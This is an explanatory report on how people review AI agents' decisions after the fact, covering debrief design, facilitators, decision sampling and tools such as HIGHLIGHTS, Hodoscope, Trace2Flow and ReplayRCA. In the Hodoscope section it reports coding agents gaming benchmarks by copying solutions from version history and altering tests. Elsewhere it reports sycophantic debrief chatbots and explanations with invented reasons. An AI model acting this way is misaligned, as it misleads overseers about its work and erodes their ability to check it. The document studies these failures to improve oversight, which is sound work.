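In the earlier experiment, the AAR/AI group averaged the equivalent of 2.3 faults out of ten, and the comparison group averaged 0.8. The table shows what to expect if one part of the review accounted for that whole difference.

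| Why-questions | Fixed order | Labels | If explaining matters | If order matters | If labels matter | If only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
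| Yes | Yes | No | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Real results would be messier, but the design makes good use of its participants. Researchers would measure the effect of the why-questions by comparing the four groups that had them with the four that did not. They could use the same participants' results to measure the effects of order and labels.

The difference in recall between the original groups was 1.12 standard deviations. If the three ingredients contributed equally and independently, each would add about 0.37. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent probability would require about 230 people, or 29 in each group. That is three and a half times as many as in the original experiment, but feasible online.

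Some parts of the review may work only in combination. If labels helped people who could move freely between decisions but not people who saw them in a fixed order, the labels would probably be useful mainly for finding decisions again. If labels helped only alongside the why-questions, they might be helping people group errors they had already explained, which is closer to what Khanna and colleagues have in mind. Detecting a combined effect of 0.37 standard deviations would take about four times as many people, so a first experiment could provide only tentative evidence of one.

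A record of everyone's clicks would help explain any differences. If the fixed order works by making people look everywhere, more people in those groups should open the part of the diagram that contains each fault. If the why-questions work by making people think, then among people who opened the same part, more of those who had to explain the agent's reasoning should notice that something is wrong.

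Finally, all eight groups would examine a new decision without questions, a set order or labels. If people who had answered the why-questions still found more faults, they would probably have learned something about the agent or about how to examine it. If their advantage disappeared, the questions would be useful only as prompts, and an assessor like Pat would need them at every review.

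## Who leads the review: a person, a form or a language model

If the review's questions help only while an assessor is answering them, someone or something has to ask them every time. In the first AAR/AI study, a researcher asked them aloud. Students in the second study wrote their answers, and participants in the 65-person experiment answered mostly on a website while a researcher supervised over Zoom. None of these studies compared different kinds of facilitator. The diagrams, recorded games and tasks also changed between studies, so comparing their results can't show what the person or the website contributed. The closest evidence comes from debriefs of people.

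### Debriefs with and without a facilitator

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected facilitators to help by steering people towards the right questions, keeping them away from irrelevant detail and making sure they set goals. The average effect was 0.75 standard deviations in the 34 samples with a facilitator and 0.25 in the two without. Leaving out the three outliers lowers the first figure to 0.53. But the two samples without a facilitator contained only 53 people or teams. If half were in a comparison group, the margin of error would be about 0.5, so debriefs without a facilitator might be just as good.

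A larger meta-analysis of 61 studies, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020), suggests that who should lead depends on the kind of review. Reviews led by participants worked best when a team was reviewing its work as a team, or when there was an objective record of what had happened. Paul (2021), who summarised this research for child welfare agencies, adds that reviews of one person's performance worked better when an expert in the subject led them, and that objective records mattered less in that case.

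AAR/AI has only one assessor, which favours using an expert, but it also has a full recording of the agent, which favours letting the assessor work without one. It also isn't obvious who the expert would be. An Army trainer knows what good navigation looks like and can correct a soldier who has drawn the wrong lesson. For Pat, the test pilot, a more senior pilot might know how the airplane should have landed, while a developer might know why it landed as it did. If experts help mainly because they know the right answer, they will help less with decisions that have no established right answer.

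The closest thing to a comparison between a person and a form comes from medical training. Kumar and Somerville (2024), in *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education*, reviewed 18 studies with 2,459 learners, most of them nursing students, who debriefed in groups after a simulation. Most of the groups without a facilitator used a written framework or checklist. Nine studies found that self-led debriefs did as well as facilitated ones on at least some measures, though five of the nine also found them worse on others. Two more studies found them worse, and only two found them better on any measure. Researchers in these studies measured outcomes with 38 instruments, including 13 of their own that they had not shown to be valid or reliable, which may explain some of the disagreement.

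This evidence slightly favours having a facilitator, but not by enough to rule out a good form. Kumar and Somerville also cite an earlier review of debriefs for individual learners, which found well-designed self-led debriefs equivalent to facilitated ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with Paul's summary.

A group left alone may agree on something false and carry it into its next case. A facilitator can prevent this only by correcting the group. In the first AAR/AI study, students credited the agent with a plan for the whole game even though a researcher sat with them and asked questions.

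Four of the studies that Kumar and Somerville reviewed combined the two approaches, usually by having learners debrief themselves before a facilitator joined them. This worked as well as or better than either approach alone. Pat could fill in a form for each landing and then discuss the answers with someone who knows the system. Pat would still have to form an independent view first, and the expert would be needed only for that discussion.

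A form's questions have to be general because they are written in advance and must suit every decision. This may not be a drawback. In *Impacts of after-action reviews on mathematical learning performance*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 125 ninth-grade students to review their solutions to mathematics problems using either general or specific questions, or to do no review. Reviewing improved performance, and general questions engaged the students more than specific ones did (*p* < 0.001). This result is mildly reassuring about questions as broad as "What actually happened?", although greater engagement does not necessarily mean better understanding.

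### What airline instructors did well and badly

Good facilitation involves more than asking set questions. Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe (2000) analysed recordings of 36 debriefings at five large US airlines in *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center. In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a crew flies a realistic flight in a simulator and then discusses it with an instructor, who is supposed to get them to analyse their own performance.

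Most instructors tried to do this, but with three-person crews their share of the talking ranged from 17 to 87 per cent. With two-person crews, instructors on average talked more than the captain and first officer combined. They asked nearly one question a minute, but 80 per cent of the time they spoke again after a single remark from one crew member. The debriefings lasted 31 minutes on average, about a third of which was spent watching video.

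Most instructors never explained how the debriefing would work or what they expected of the crew, although this was the easiest failure to fix. Many also gave their own verdict before asking for the crew's, filled silences too quickly, accepted superficial descriptions of events, or didn't ask why things had gone well. On the rating scale that Dismukes and colleagues developed, instructors score higher if they wait at least three seconds after asking a question.

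A rater listened to each tape twice, first to score the instructor and then the crew. Crews analysed their flights in more depth when the instructor encouraged them to (a correlation of 0.72), and the instructor's overall score accounted for nearly half of the variation in the crew's. Dismukes and colleagues conclude that facilitation works, but they measured how crews took part in the discussion and did not check whether they flew better afterwards. The same person also gave both sets of scores, as in the military medics' reviews.

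A printed form avoids several of these mistakes. It gives the procedure in the same words every time, lets Pat think for as long as necessary before answering, and contains no verdict on the landing. But it can't follow up. If Pat writes that the airplane landed "because the runway was clear", a good instructor would ask how the airplane could have predicted the gust. With a form, Pat would just go on to the next question.

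From their seat in the simulator, instructors could also see things that the crews missed. Dismukes and colleagues think instructors should bring these observations into the discussion and not hold them back for fear of lecturing. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a record of what the agent was doing internally. Few human facilitators could search that record during a session, but a language model might be able to.

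### Asking a language model about an AI partner

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, has built After-Action Explanation, a tool for this purpose. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* describes its use with Minecraft, a game in which players gather blocks and build with them. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house to a set design. The agent can collect materials and make tools but can't place blocks, so neither can work efficiently without the other.

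The agent follows a decision tree, a set of if-then rules written by people. The rules are grouped into five phases, and the agent moves to the next phase when a certain percentage of the house is complete. During the game, the software records video from both players' viewpoints and logs each change in what they are doing and carrying. It also logs the agent's current phase and the rule that selected its action.

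When the person replays the films, marks on the timeline show where the agent made decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4 answers the person's questions. With every question, it receives the log, a document describing the task and the agent, the conversation so far, and the time showing on the film, but not the film itself.

In the paper's example, a person asks which phase the agent was in while it chopped unneeded wood. GPT-4 can use the time on the film to find the right log entry, and the document to explain what the agent does in that phase. The paper does not give GPT-4's answer, but suppose GPT-4 said that the agent gathers wood until the house is 20 per cent complete. The person would then realise that the agent was responding to the state of the house, not to the wood in the person's inventory. In the next game, the person could start placing blocks sooner so that the agent moved on to something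 more useful.

The person asks the questions, and can get an answer without first predicting what the agent should do or explaining why it did something. The tool answers questions but doesn't lead the review, so it depends on the person to notice that something is odd. Someone who was busy with the roof and never saw the agent chopping wood would have no reason to ask about it. The document that goes to GPT-4 can include instructions on how to respond, so a designer could probably have it ask for the person's own explanation first.

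The paper proposes a test with users but doesn't report one. People would play three rounds, and some would use the tool after each round. The researchers would introduce random errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether people could tell why it was behaving strangely. That would test mental models better than asking whether people liked the tool. But the group without the tool would also have no films to watch, so any benefit might come from the films alone. A third group with the films and the log, but no chat, would show what the language model adds.

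### Clear explanations that may be wrong

The StarCraft agent's diagrams came directly from its calculations. The false predictions in them were the agent's errors, which the exercise was meant to find. A language model describing an agent's reasoning can add errors of its own. If GPT-4 replied that the agent was stocking up on wood for the roof, the person might accept this plausible but invented reason and never discover how the phases work. An invented reason can also make sound behaviour look like a fault.

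Two studies cited in the Lincoln Laboratory paper offer some evidence that this happens. In a 2024 study, Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues used a language model to explain a robot's behaviour from its log files. People found the explanations clear, but the explanations were not consistently accurate. In a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, users preferred a language model's explanations of a robot to explanations generated by fixed rules. These findings are worrying because an assessor can't use clarity as a sign that an explanation is true.

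Language models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones would probably misread a log less often. But even a better model can only guess at anything the log doesn't record, such as why the agent paused beside a storage chest.

How serious this is depends on the agent. The log of the decision-tree agent records the rule behind each action, so an assessor can check GPT-4's account against the log. The Minecraft software also includes an agent run by a language model. Its records include its conversation with the person and the commands it chose, but there is no rule to look up, so GPT-4's account of why that agent did something would be one language model's interpretation of another's output.

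A sensible precaution would be to show the relevant log entry next to every answer and have the model state plainly when the log contains no reason. Assessors could also write down their own explanation before they ask, as they do in AAR/AI, so that they at least notice when the two accounts differ.

### Chatbots that debrief medical students

Medical educators have started to let language models lead debriefs, but they have hardly tested the results. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education* (Alnazawi and Almarhabi, 2026) found only seven studies of AI in debriefing, none of them a randomised trial. In six of the seven, the software analysed conversations or assisted the instructor. One of these six found that 15 novice instructors did 56 per cent of the talking, the same habit that Dismukes and colleagues observed in the 1990s. In another,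 ChatGPT-4o wrote reports on teamwork for instructors to use. Experts valued the quotations and the structure, but the reports sometimes attributed remarks to the wrong person or generalised too far.

Only one study, by Gonzalez and Nagendran in 2025, had AI lead the debrief. After an on-screen simulation, 52 nursing students talked through their performance with a conversational program. The time they spent on this did not correlate significantly with their grades. That is weak evidence about whether the debrief worked, because the study had no group with a human facilitator and weaker students may have needed longer.

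Software has successfully replaced an instructor in a narrower task. *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing* (Stocks, Place and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which learners practised surgery in virtual reality. Those who got feedback from an AI system performed better technically and transferred their skills better than those taught remotely by experts. The system, which was not a chatbot, measured how learners moved their instruments and compared the measurements with set standards. But Pat has no such standard for judging the airplane.

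Stocks and colleagues also report that chatbots that lead debriefs tend to be too positive, sometimes to the point of sycophancy, and may not challenge learners enough, though learners often remained self-critical. When an AI agent is under review, the chatbot would more likely flatter the assessor's opinion than the agent. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with Pat whether Pat called a landing reckless or skilful, so Pat would become more confident without learning anything about the airplane.

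### Questions that suggest a fault

A facilitator can also influence the verdict just by choosing what to ask. In the airline debriefings, the more an instructor talked about what had gone wrong, the more the crew did too (a correlation of 0.61), and the same was true of ways to improve (0.67). Dismukes and colleagues had the impression that instructors mostly set the direction. The correlations can't confirm this, because a badly flown exercise gives everyone more to criticise.

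The same thing could easily happen in a review of an AI agent. "What would you change?" implies that something needs changing, and an assessor asked this at every decision point may start to invent objections. Telling people to look for problems, as the researcher did in the 65-person experiment, makes the suggestion stronger. Some members of the AAR/AI group still used labels such as "no problem", so people can resist the suggestion, but it is unknown how many gave in to it.

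The effect of a question's wording is easier to study with a form than with a live facilitator, because everyone sees the same words. Researchers could ask half of the assessors what was wrong with a decision and the other half whether anything was wrong with it, then count the false alarms. A language model could ask either question, but its follow-up questions would vary from person to person, so the researchers would need to read the transcripts to see what it had suggested. With any facilitator, the test would work only if some of the decisions were sound.

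## Choosing which decisions to review

A facilitator influences the verdict even before asking questions, because the assessor judges the whole agent from the few decisions the facilitator chooses. Pat, the test pilot, would form a different opinion of the airplane after eight calm landings than after eight in a crosswind.

### How many decisions it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault affects 2 per cent of an agent's decisions, and the facilitator picks decisions independently at random. Each decision has a 98 per cent chance of being free of the fault, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* decisions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

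Reviewing eight decisions, as students did in the first AAR/AI study, gives a 15 per cent chance of finding the fault. A better than even chance takes 35 decisions, and a 95 per cent chance takes 149. At that study's pace of five to seven minutes per decision, 149 reviews would take about 12 to 17 hours. These figures assume that assessors recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they need 299 decisions for the same 95 per cent chance.

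Finding no faults in eight decisions is weak evidence that an agent decides well. If a quarter of its decisions were faulty, a random sample of eight would still include no faulty ones 10 per cent of the time.

Faults often cluster, as when the StarCraft agent predicted rising base health just before it lost. Clustering matters most when the facilitator takes decisions from only a few games. The table shows the chance that a review of 160 decisions includes at least one faulty decision, assuming 50 games of 20 decisions each and 20 faulty decisions in total.

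| How the facilitator picks 160 decisions | One faulty decision in each of 20 games | All 20 faulty decisions in one game |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 50 games | 97% | 97% |
| Every decision in 8 random games | 99% | 16% |

Each AAR/AI study took the decisions for review from a single recorded game, so everyone could easily have missed a fault that appears only in certain kinds of game.

Clustering helps an assessor who can guess where the faults are. In the example where the airplane gets half of its crosswind landings wrong and everything else right, Pat has a 34 per cent chance of seeing an error if he reviews eight random decisions out of 1,000, and more than a 99 per cent chance if he reviews eight crosswind landings.

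### From the whole game to one decision

In the 65-person experiment, the researchers chose two decisions they already knew were faulty. Real assessors have nobody to do this for them, so Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021, *Why did my AI agent lose?*) redesigned the Oregon State software to let assessors find such decisions themselves.

Their tool applies the review's questions at three levels. At the episode level, the assessor looks at a timeline of the whole game, with charts of base health, the troops in each lane, and the agent's estimated chance of winning with each purchase it considered. The assessor notes on a form which moments deserve a closer look. At the decision level, the assessor predicts what the agent will do, watches the recording and describes what happened. At the explanation level, the assessor opens the agent's diagram of possible futures, which at first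 hides the details of most purchases.

Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Jane, who knows StarCraft II and wants to know why the agent lost. On the timeline, she sees the health of the agent's bottom base start to fall sharply at decision point 13. The troop charts show the opponent gaining an advantage in that lane from about decision point 11. She looks at that decision point and finds that the opponent bought nine marines when the agent had expected a single immortal.

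Jane predicts that the agent will respond in the bottom lane. She plays the recording, and the agent buys in the top lane instead. In the diagram for decision point 12, most purchases have a 98 or 99 per cent chance of winning, including many in the bottom lane. She concludes that the agent saw the threat but underestimated its urgency, and suggests training it on more situations like this.

She then goes back to the timeline to look for other problems. For most of the game, the agent expected nearly any purchase to win, but from decision point 13 its estimates swing wildly. She opens that diagram and finds two purchases that differ by just one marine. The agent gives the larger purchase a 98.7 per cent chance of winning and the smaller one 0.5 per cent. Jane reports that the component that predicts the next state seems oversensitive to marines. (The component that estimates the chance of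 winning could equally be responsible, and Khanna and colleagues classed a very similar fault that way.)

This is a usage scenario that Tabatabai and colleagues wrote around problems they had found in their own agent. They report no test of the tool with users. The scenario shows that someone can get from the timeline to the fault, but a user who doesn't know the fault is there may not follow the same steps.

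The timeline also weakens the protection against hindsight bias that AAR/AI gets from asking for a prediction first. When Jane wrote that the agent should respond in the bottom lane, she already knew that it would lose its base there. One remedy would be to have one person choose decisions from the timeline and another review them.

Once Jane has found a fault, she can use software to look for more examples. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) store all of the same agent's diagrams in a database and let people write rules that its predictions should never break. A rule can say that base health never rises, or that swapping the two lanes should not change the chance of winning. The software then finds every violation. Jane could write a rule that one extra marine should never change the chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points, and learn how often the agent breaks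 it. AI researchers who tried the system found previously unknown flaws. A rule avoids the sampling problem because it covers every stored decision, but someone has to think of it first, and reviewing a few decisions closely is a good way to come up with one.

### Showing the moments when most is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018) automated the choice in *HIGHLIGHTS*, with a method that makes a short video of an agent's most important moments. The method calculates a moment's importance by subtracting the Q-value of the worst available action from the Q-value of the best. An action's Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking it.

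Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, where going left is worth 1,000 points and going right 980. The importance of the moment is the difference, 20. If a ghost on the right reduces the value of going that way to 200, the importance rises to 800. The method runs many games and keeps the most important moments, with a few seconds of play around each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already in the film and keeping the more important of the two. Neither version checks whether the agent made a mistake, so a film of an agent that handles every ghost perfectly will still show many encounters with ghosts.

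Amir and Amir tested the films with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people watched films of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one. The films showed moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, random moments, or the first moments of play.

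With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high as with the first moments and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. If people were right half the time with random moments, they would be right about 70 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random moments, and 5.2 times as high with the more varied films.

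The first moments of play misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and some viewers expected those risks to end its game sooner. Without guidance, most people would probably watch an agent from the beginning until time runs out.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the middle agent with the best one were more accurate after seeing moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS than after seeing random ones, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short film has left out.

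Picking the better of two players is easier than finding out what is wrong with one. The method also depends on the agent's own estimates, so it can miss a danger that the agent misses. In Jane's game, it would select decision point 13, where the estimates ranged from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. It could well miss decision point 12, where the agent left its base exposed, because the agent rated most of the purchases there equally. *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes showing moments when two agents disagree, which might help if the second agent recognised the threat.

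### Looking for the cause of a fault

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a tool that lets people request their own clips. Their simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used menus to request clips, such as ones where the car starts in lane 2 and ends in lane 4. The other five could look through 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen.

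Everyone first guessed the trigger after watching the same two clips, then used their tool to check. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3. The average rose from 1.0 to 1.9 among those who requested clips, and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 among those with the ready-made selection. Four of the eight people who requested clips ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who had the ready-made selection. The groups were tiny and started at different levels, so the scores alone are weak evidence about which tool works better.

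The students' complaints are more informative. The ready-made clips tended to show moments close to a crash, often without the event that caused it. The clips also made it hard to disprove an idea. Someone who suspects that lane 2 is the trigger needs to see the car in lane 2 when nothing goes wrong, and clips of near-crashes rarely show that. One student said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Three of the five gave up the right answer for a vaguer one.

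An assessor therefore needs some good decisions for comparison, even when the only aim is to explain the bad ones. A facilitator who finds a crosswind landing that went wrong should look for one that went well in the same wind.

### Selecting from long records

The problem is larger with agents built on language models, which may take thousands of actions. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that finds actions that are unusually common in one group, such as one model's attempts at a test that several models have taken. A language model summarises each action, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. The tool colours areas red where one group has more actions than the others, and a person reads a few examples from those areas.

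In one case, a coding agent looked through a project's version history, which contained the solutions to its tasks. It did this in 79 of its 4,006 actions (2 per cent), and these formed a visible cluster on the map. The table shows the average number of actions someone would have to read to reach the first confirmed problem in this case and two others.

| Test | Problem | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
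|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Finding solutions in the version history | 3 | 29 |
| Commit0 | Recovering deleted code from the version history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Altering the tests on unsolvable tasks | 4 | 91 |

The figure of 29 is lower than the 50 or so expected from a share of 2 per cent, perhaps because the rule for confirming a problem also counted other commands. A program applied that rule, so the figures hold only for a reader who recognises every problem on sight. Still, the Commit0 problem was new, and when the test's maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent. The choice of method also matters, since another way of comparing groups required reading 87 actions on SWE-bench, three times as many as reading at random.

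Hodoscope can't pick out a fault that every group shares equally. A language model that reads the record could in principle find one, but Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that this is unreliable. They cut off the records of 100 real sessions just before the user objected to something a coding agent had done, then asked eight language models to identify the decision the user should check and cite the evidence for it.

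Given the raw record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. When software first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, this rose to between 37 and 61 per cent. Longer records were harder, with three of the models averaging 67 per cent on the shortest third of raw records and 42 per cent on the longest third. A user had noticed each of these decisions, and the ones that users miss may be harder still.

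Another approach is to use a human reviewer only when automated judges are unsure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents that use software tools, sends a record to a human reviewer if the judges disagree, if their confidence is low or if something unexplained happened. The reviewer then sees the disputed part. This saves time, but nobody checks a mistake that all the judges make confidently. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the version history for a solution, the model called the search a routine step until they gave it a report of the problem.

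### Finding faults or judging how common they are

All of these methods find faults faster by showing an unrepresentative part of the agent's behaviour. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 decisions are faulty, and the facilitator picks four of those and four sound ones. Half of the decisions under review are wrong, but the agent is wrong only one time in 50. An assessor who assumes the reviewed decisions are typical will override the agent far too often. If the facilitator instead picks eight decisions at random, the assessor will most likely see no faults and may trust the agent everywhere.

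Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give too much or too little weight to an event unless the film also conveys how likely it is. They did not test this, and neither they nor Amitai and colleagues asked participants how often the agent failed. It is therefore unclear how much a selection of dramatic moments distorts people's estimates of the failure rate, or whether telling them how the moments were chosen would correct those estimates.

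A facilitator can use one set of decisions to look for faults and a random set to estimate how common they are. If the facilitator knows how many decisions of each kind the agent makes, a single review can serve both purposes. Suppose Pat reviews ten of the 100 crosswind landings and ten of the other 900 decisions, and finds five errors, all in crosswinds. The raw error rate is 25 per cent. But crosswind landings, half of which were wrong in the sample, are only a tenth of all decisions, so the proper estimate is 5 per cent. That estimate is still rough. If a quarter of the other decisions were wrong, Pat would still have about a 6 per cent chance of picking ten sound ones, so Pat needs a much larger sample of ordinary flying before calling it safe.

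## Reviewing the finished work of language-model agents

Once a facilitator has picked decisions to review, the assessor needs to see each one in a form they can judge. The Oregon State group could use a diagram because their StarCraft agent chose from a list of possible purchases and calculated a predicted result for each. An agent built on a language model usually has no such list. It can search the web, edit a file, run a program it has just written or send an email, and it leaves no calculations about the other actions it could have taken.

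A language-model agent leaves a record of every tool it used and every result it received, often with reasoning text the model produced before each action. These records can be very long. The 100 coding sessions in which Sun and colleagues looked for questionable decisions averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The reasoning text is more output from the model, so the reason it gives may not be what produced the action, even though the text seems to serve the same purpose as the StarCraft agent's diagram. A coding agent may write that it is deleting a file because the file is out of date, when it would have deleted the file even if it were current. An assessor can use the text as a clue to the cause, but should look for a way to check it.

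### A chat record and a workflow

*From Review to Reuse* tests whether people review an agent's work better with an organised picture of it. The study's software, Trace2Flow, uses a language model to turn the record of a finished task into a workflow, a chart with a box for each step and lines showing which results the agent passed to which later steps. Reviewers can open a box to see the step's input and output, and can rerun the step.

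The 20 participants were 18 to 32 years old and used AI agents at least weekly. Seven had also recently built or edited automated workflows. After a practice task, each person reviewed two or three finished tasks, at least one with the workflow and one without. In both conditions they had the original prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone who reviewed a task saw the same mistake. Participants first judged whether the agent had completed the task, then answered questions about how the agent had approached it.

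The workflow helped people understand the agent's process. They answered 82 per cent of the questions about it correctly, compared with 57 per cent when they had only the chat record (*p* < 0.05). They also named 94 per cent of the agent's main steps instead of 78 per cent, and 84 per cent of its tools instead of 66 per cent. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the workflow displays the steps and tools that people had to name.

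Judging whether the agent had done the task was harder. People were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow (65 per cent) and in 7 of 23 without it (30 per cent). The difference is statistically significant after adjusting for the task and the person, but its size is very uncertain. The odds of a correct verdict could be between about 2 and 100 times as high with the workflow. People using the workflow got most of the questions about the process right, but about a third of their verdicts were still wrong.

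Every task contained a mistake, so a reviewer who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score. As in the 65-person experiment, the results can't show whether people got better at spotting mistakes or just became more suspicious.

The table shows the number of correct verdicts for each task.

| Task | What went wrong | Chat record only | With workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs for a developer job | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
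| Sort news articles by relevance | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Catalogue books in three sheets | The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a sheet | The agent added the old reviews as well | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The workflow helped most when the agent's mistake changed the shape of the diagram. In the book task, one participant saw branches leading to two sheets and remarked that there should be a third. In the customer-review task, the agent read the old reviews, but no line connected them to the step that should have used them to filter the new ones. That missing line was easy to overlook, and four of the six people with the workflow did.

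### The CV with a fictional address

In the CV task, the agent had to screen three applicants, and the prompt required the successful candidate to be based in Europe. One CV listed a location that does not exist, and the agent counted it as European. The mistake was barely visible in the chart of the agent's steps because it lay in how the agent interpreted one line of one document. To catch it, a reviewer had to open the CV, notice the location and doubt that it was real. Three of the six people who used the workflow reached the right verdict, only one more than without it.

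One participant who wrongly approved the work had counted three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results, one of them marked as a fit, and assumed the work was correct. They compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry. A workflow makes that kind of check easier because it shows at a glance that the agent read the files and wrote the results, but reviewers can still approve the work without reading the CVs.

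AAR/AI might have done better here, because assessors say what should happen before they see what did. To say which of three candidates qualifies, for example, they would have to find out where each one lives. But the study tested a structured record, not a facilitated debrief. Nobody led participants through the run, asked them to predict a step, or had them explain the agent's choices before they gave a verdict.

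The screen recordings offer some indirect support for guiding people. In 23 sessions, participants compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output, and 17 of their verdicts were right. In the other 23 sessions, only 5 were. The pattern held among people without the workflow: those who made such comparisons were right 6 times out of 10, and the others once in 13. Every reviewer could be given a printed form with an instruction to compare the prompt with the output. However, participants chose how to review, and careful people probably both compare more and judge better.

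Participants then attempted a related task, such as screening the same candidates for an AI engineering job, by either editing the workflow or writing a new prompt. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 13 of 23 with a prompt, which is not a significant difference. Editing a workflow and writing a prompt are different skills, so the comparison can't show whether a better understanding of the first task helped with the second.

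The researchers had also refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks they used in the study. On other tasks, the language model might draw a workflow that omits something the agent did, and a reviewer who relied on the workflow would have no reason to look for it.

Sun and colleagues organise records in a similar way, but they tested the result on language models rather than human reviewers, using a benchmark whose answer key people had checked. In its SilentSwap part, each of 100 software projects contains five planted changes that contradict the project's documentation but pass its existing tests. Organising the code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered lines from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what the changes did stayed at 0.60. Human reviewers may also find the right place without understanding what is wrong there.

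Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which the coding agent Codex told the user about a problem only when equipped with their software. In one, data reserved for testing a model had leaked into its training and produced a false improvement. These cases show that such software can bring a decision to a person's attention, but not how well people then judge it.

### Rerunning a task from a changed step

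Suppose an assessor concludes that an agent paid the wrong refund because it never read the refund policy. The record may show that the agent didn't open the policy, but not that reading it would have helped. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a way to test this. Their agents work in the back office of a simulated online shop, and the software can restore the shop to its exact state before any step.

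A language model reads the record of a failed task, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the shop, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue by itself. It does this five times because the agent's behavior varies between runs.

Some of these attempts would have succeeded without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted agents at a random step and repeated the original action, the agents completed the task 28 per cent of the time. They therefore compare every correction with a placebo, in which the agent's original action is the one carried out at the same step, again five times:

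Causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

In their worked example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued its last refund at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. An automatic check found that the email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models tried to diagnose the failure, and the table shows three of their answers.

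| Proposed correction | Success after new action | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The reruns are evidence against a miscalculated refund as the explanation, because the agent never succeeded with the larger refund. Someone who read only the record might well accept that explanation, since it is plausible. With only five attempts, though, a difference of three successes to none would arise by chance about one time in six, so an assessor who needs to be sure about a single failure should run more.

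A successful correction also doesn't prove that the failure began at that step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could fix the outcome, and so could correcting the refund. The first correction is more informative for an assessor who wants to know why the agent failed, because it tests whether the agent lacked information. Correcting the refund would work whatever had caused the mistake.

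A failed correction can also mislead. If the agent made two independent mistakes, correctly diagnosing and fixing one will not rescue the task. For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models found a repair that worked. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51 points on causal repair, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

No people took part in this test, but the method would suit AAR/AI, in which assessors already say what they would change. Software could try the change and show them the result, which would give them some of the feedback that Pat, the test pilot, lacks.

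Canale and Soulis also tested four of the models on the same failures as they unfolded. The models had one chance to replace an irreversible action, such as a refund, and were not told whether the task would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards to 31 when it had to step in during the task (*p* = 0.002). The other three models showed no significant difference. Although it comes from only one model, the drop is a reason not to assume that someone who explains a bad landing well will also know when to take over.

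The method requires a world that software can restore. In a simulated shop, it is possible to take back an email.

### How METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident

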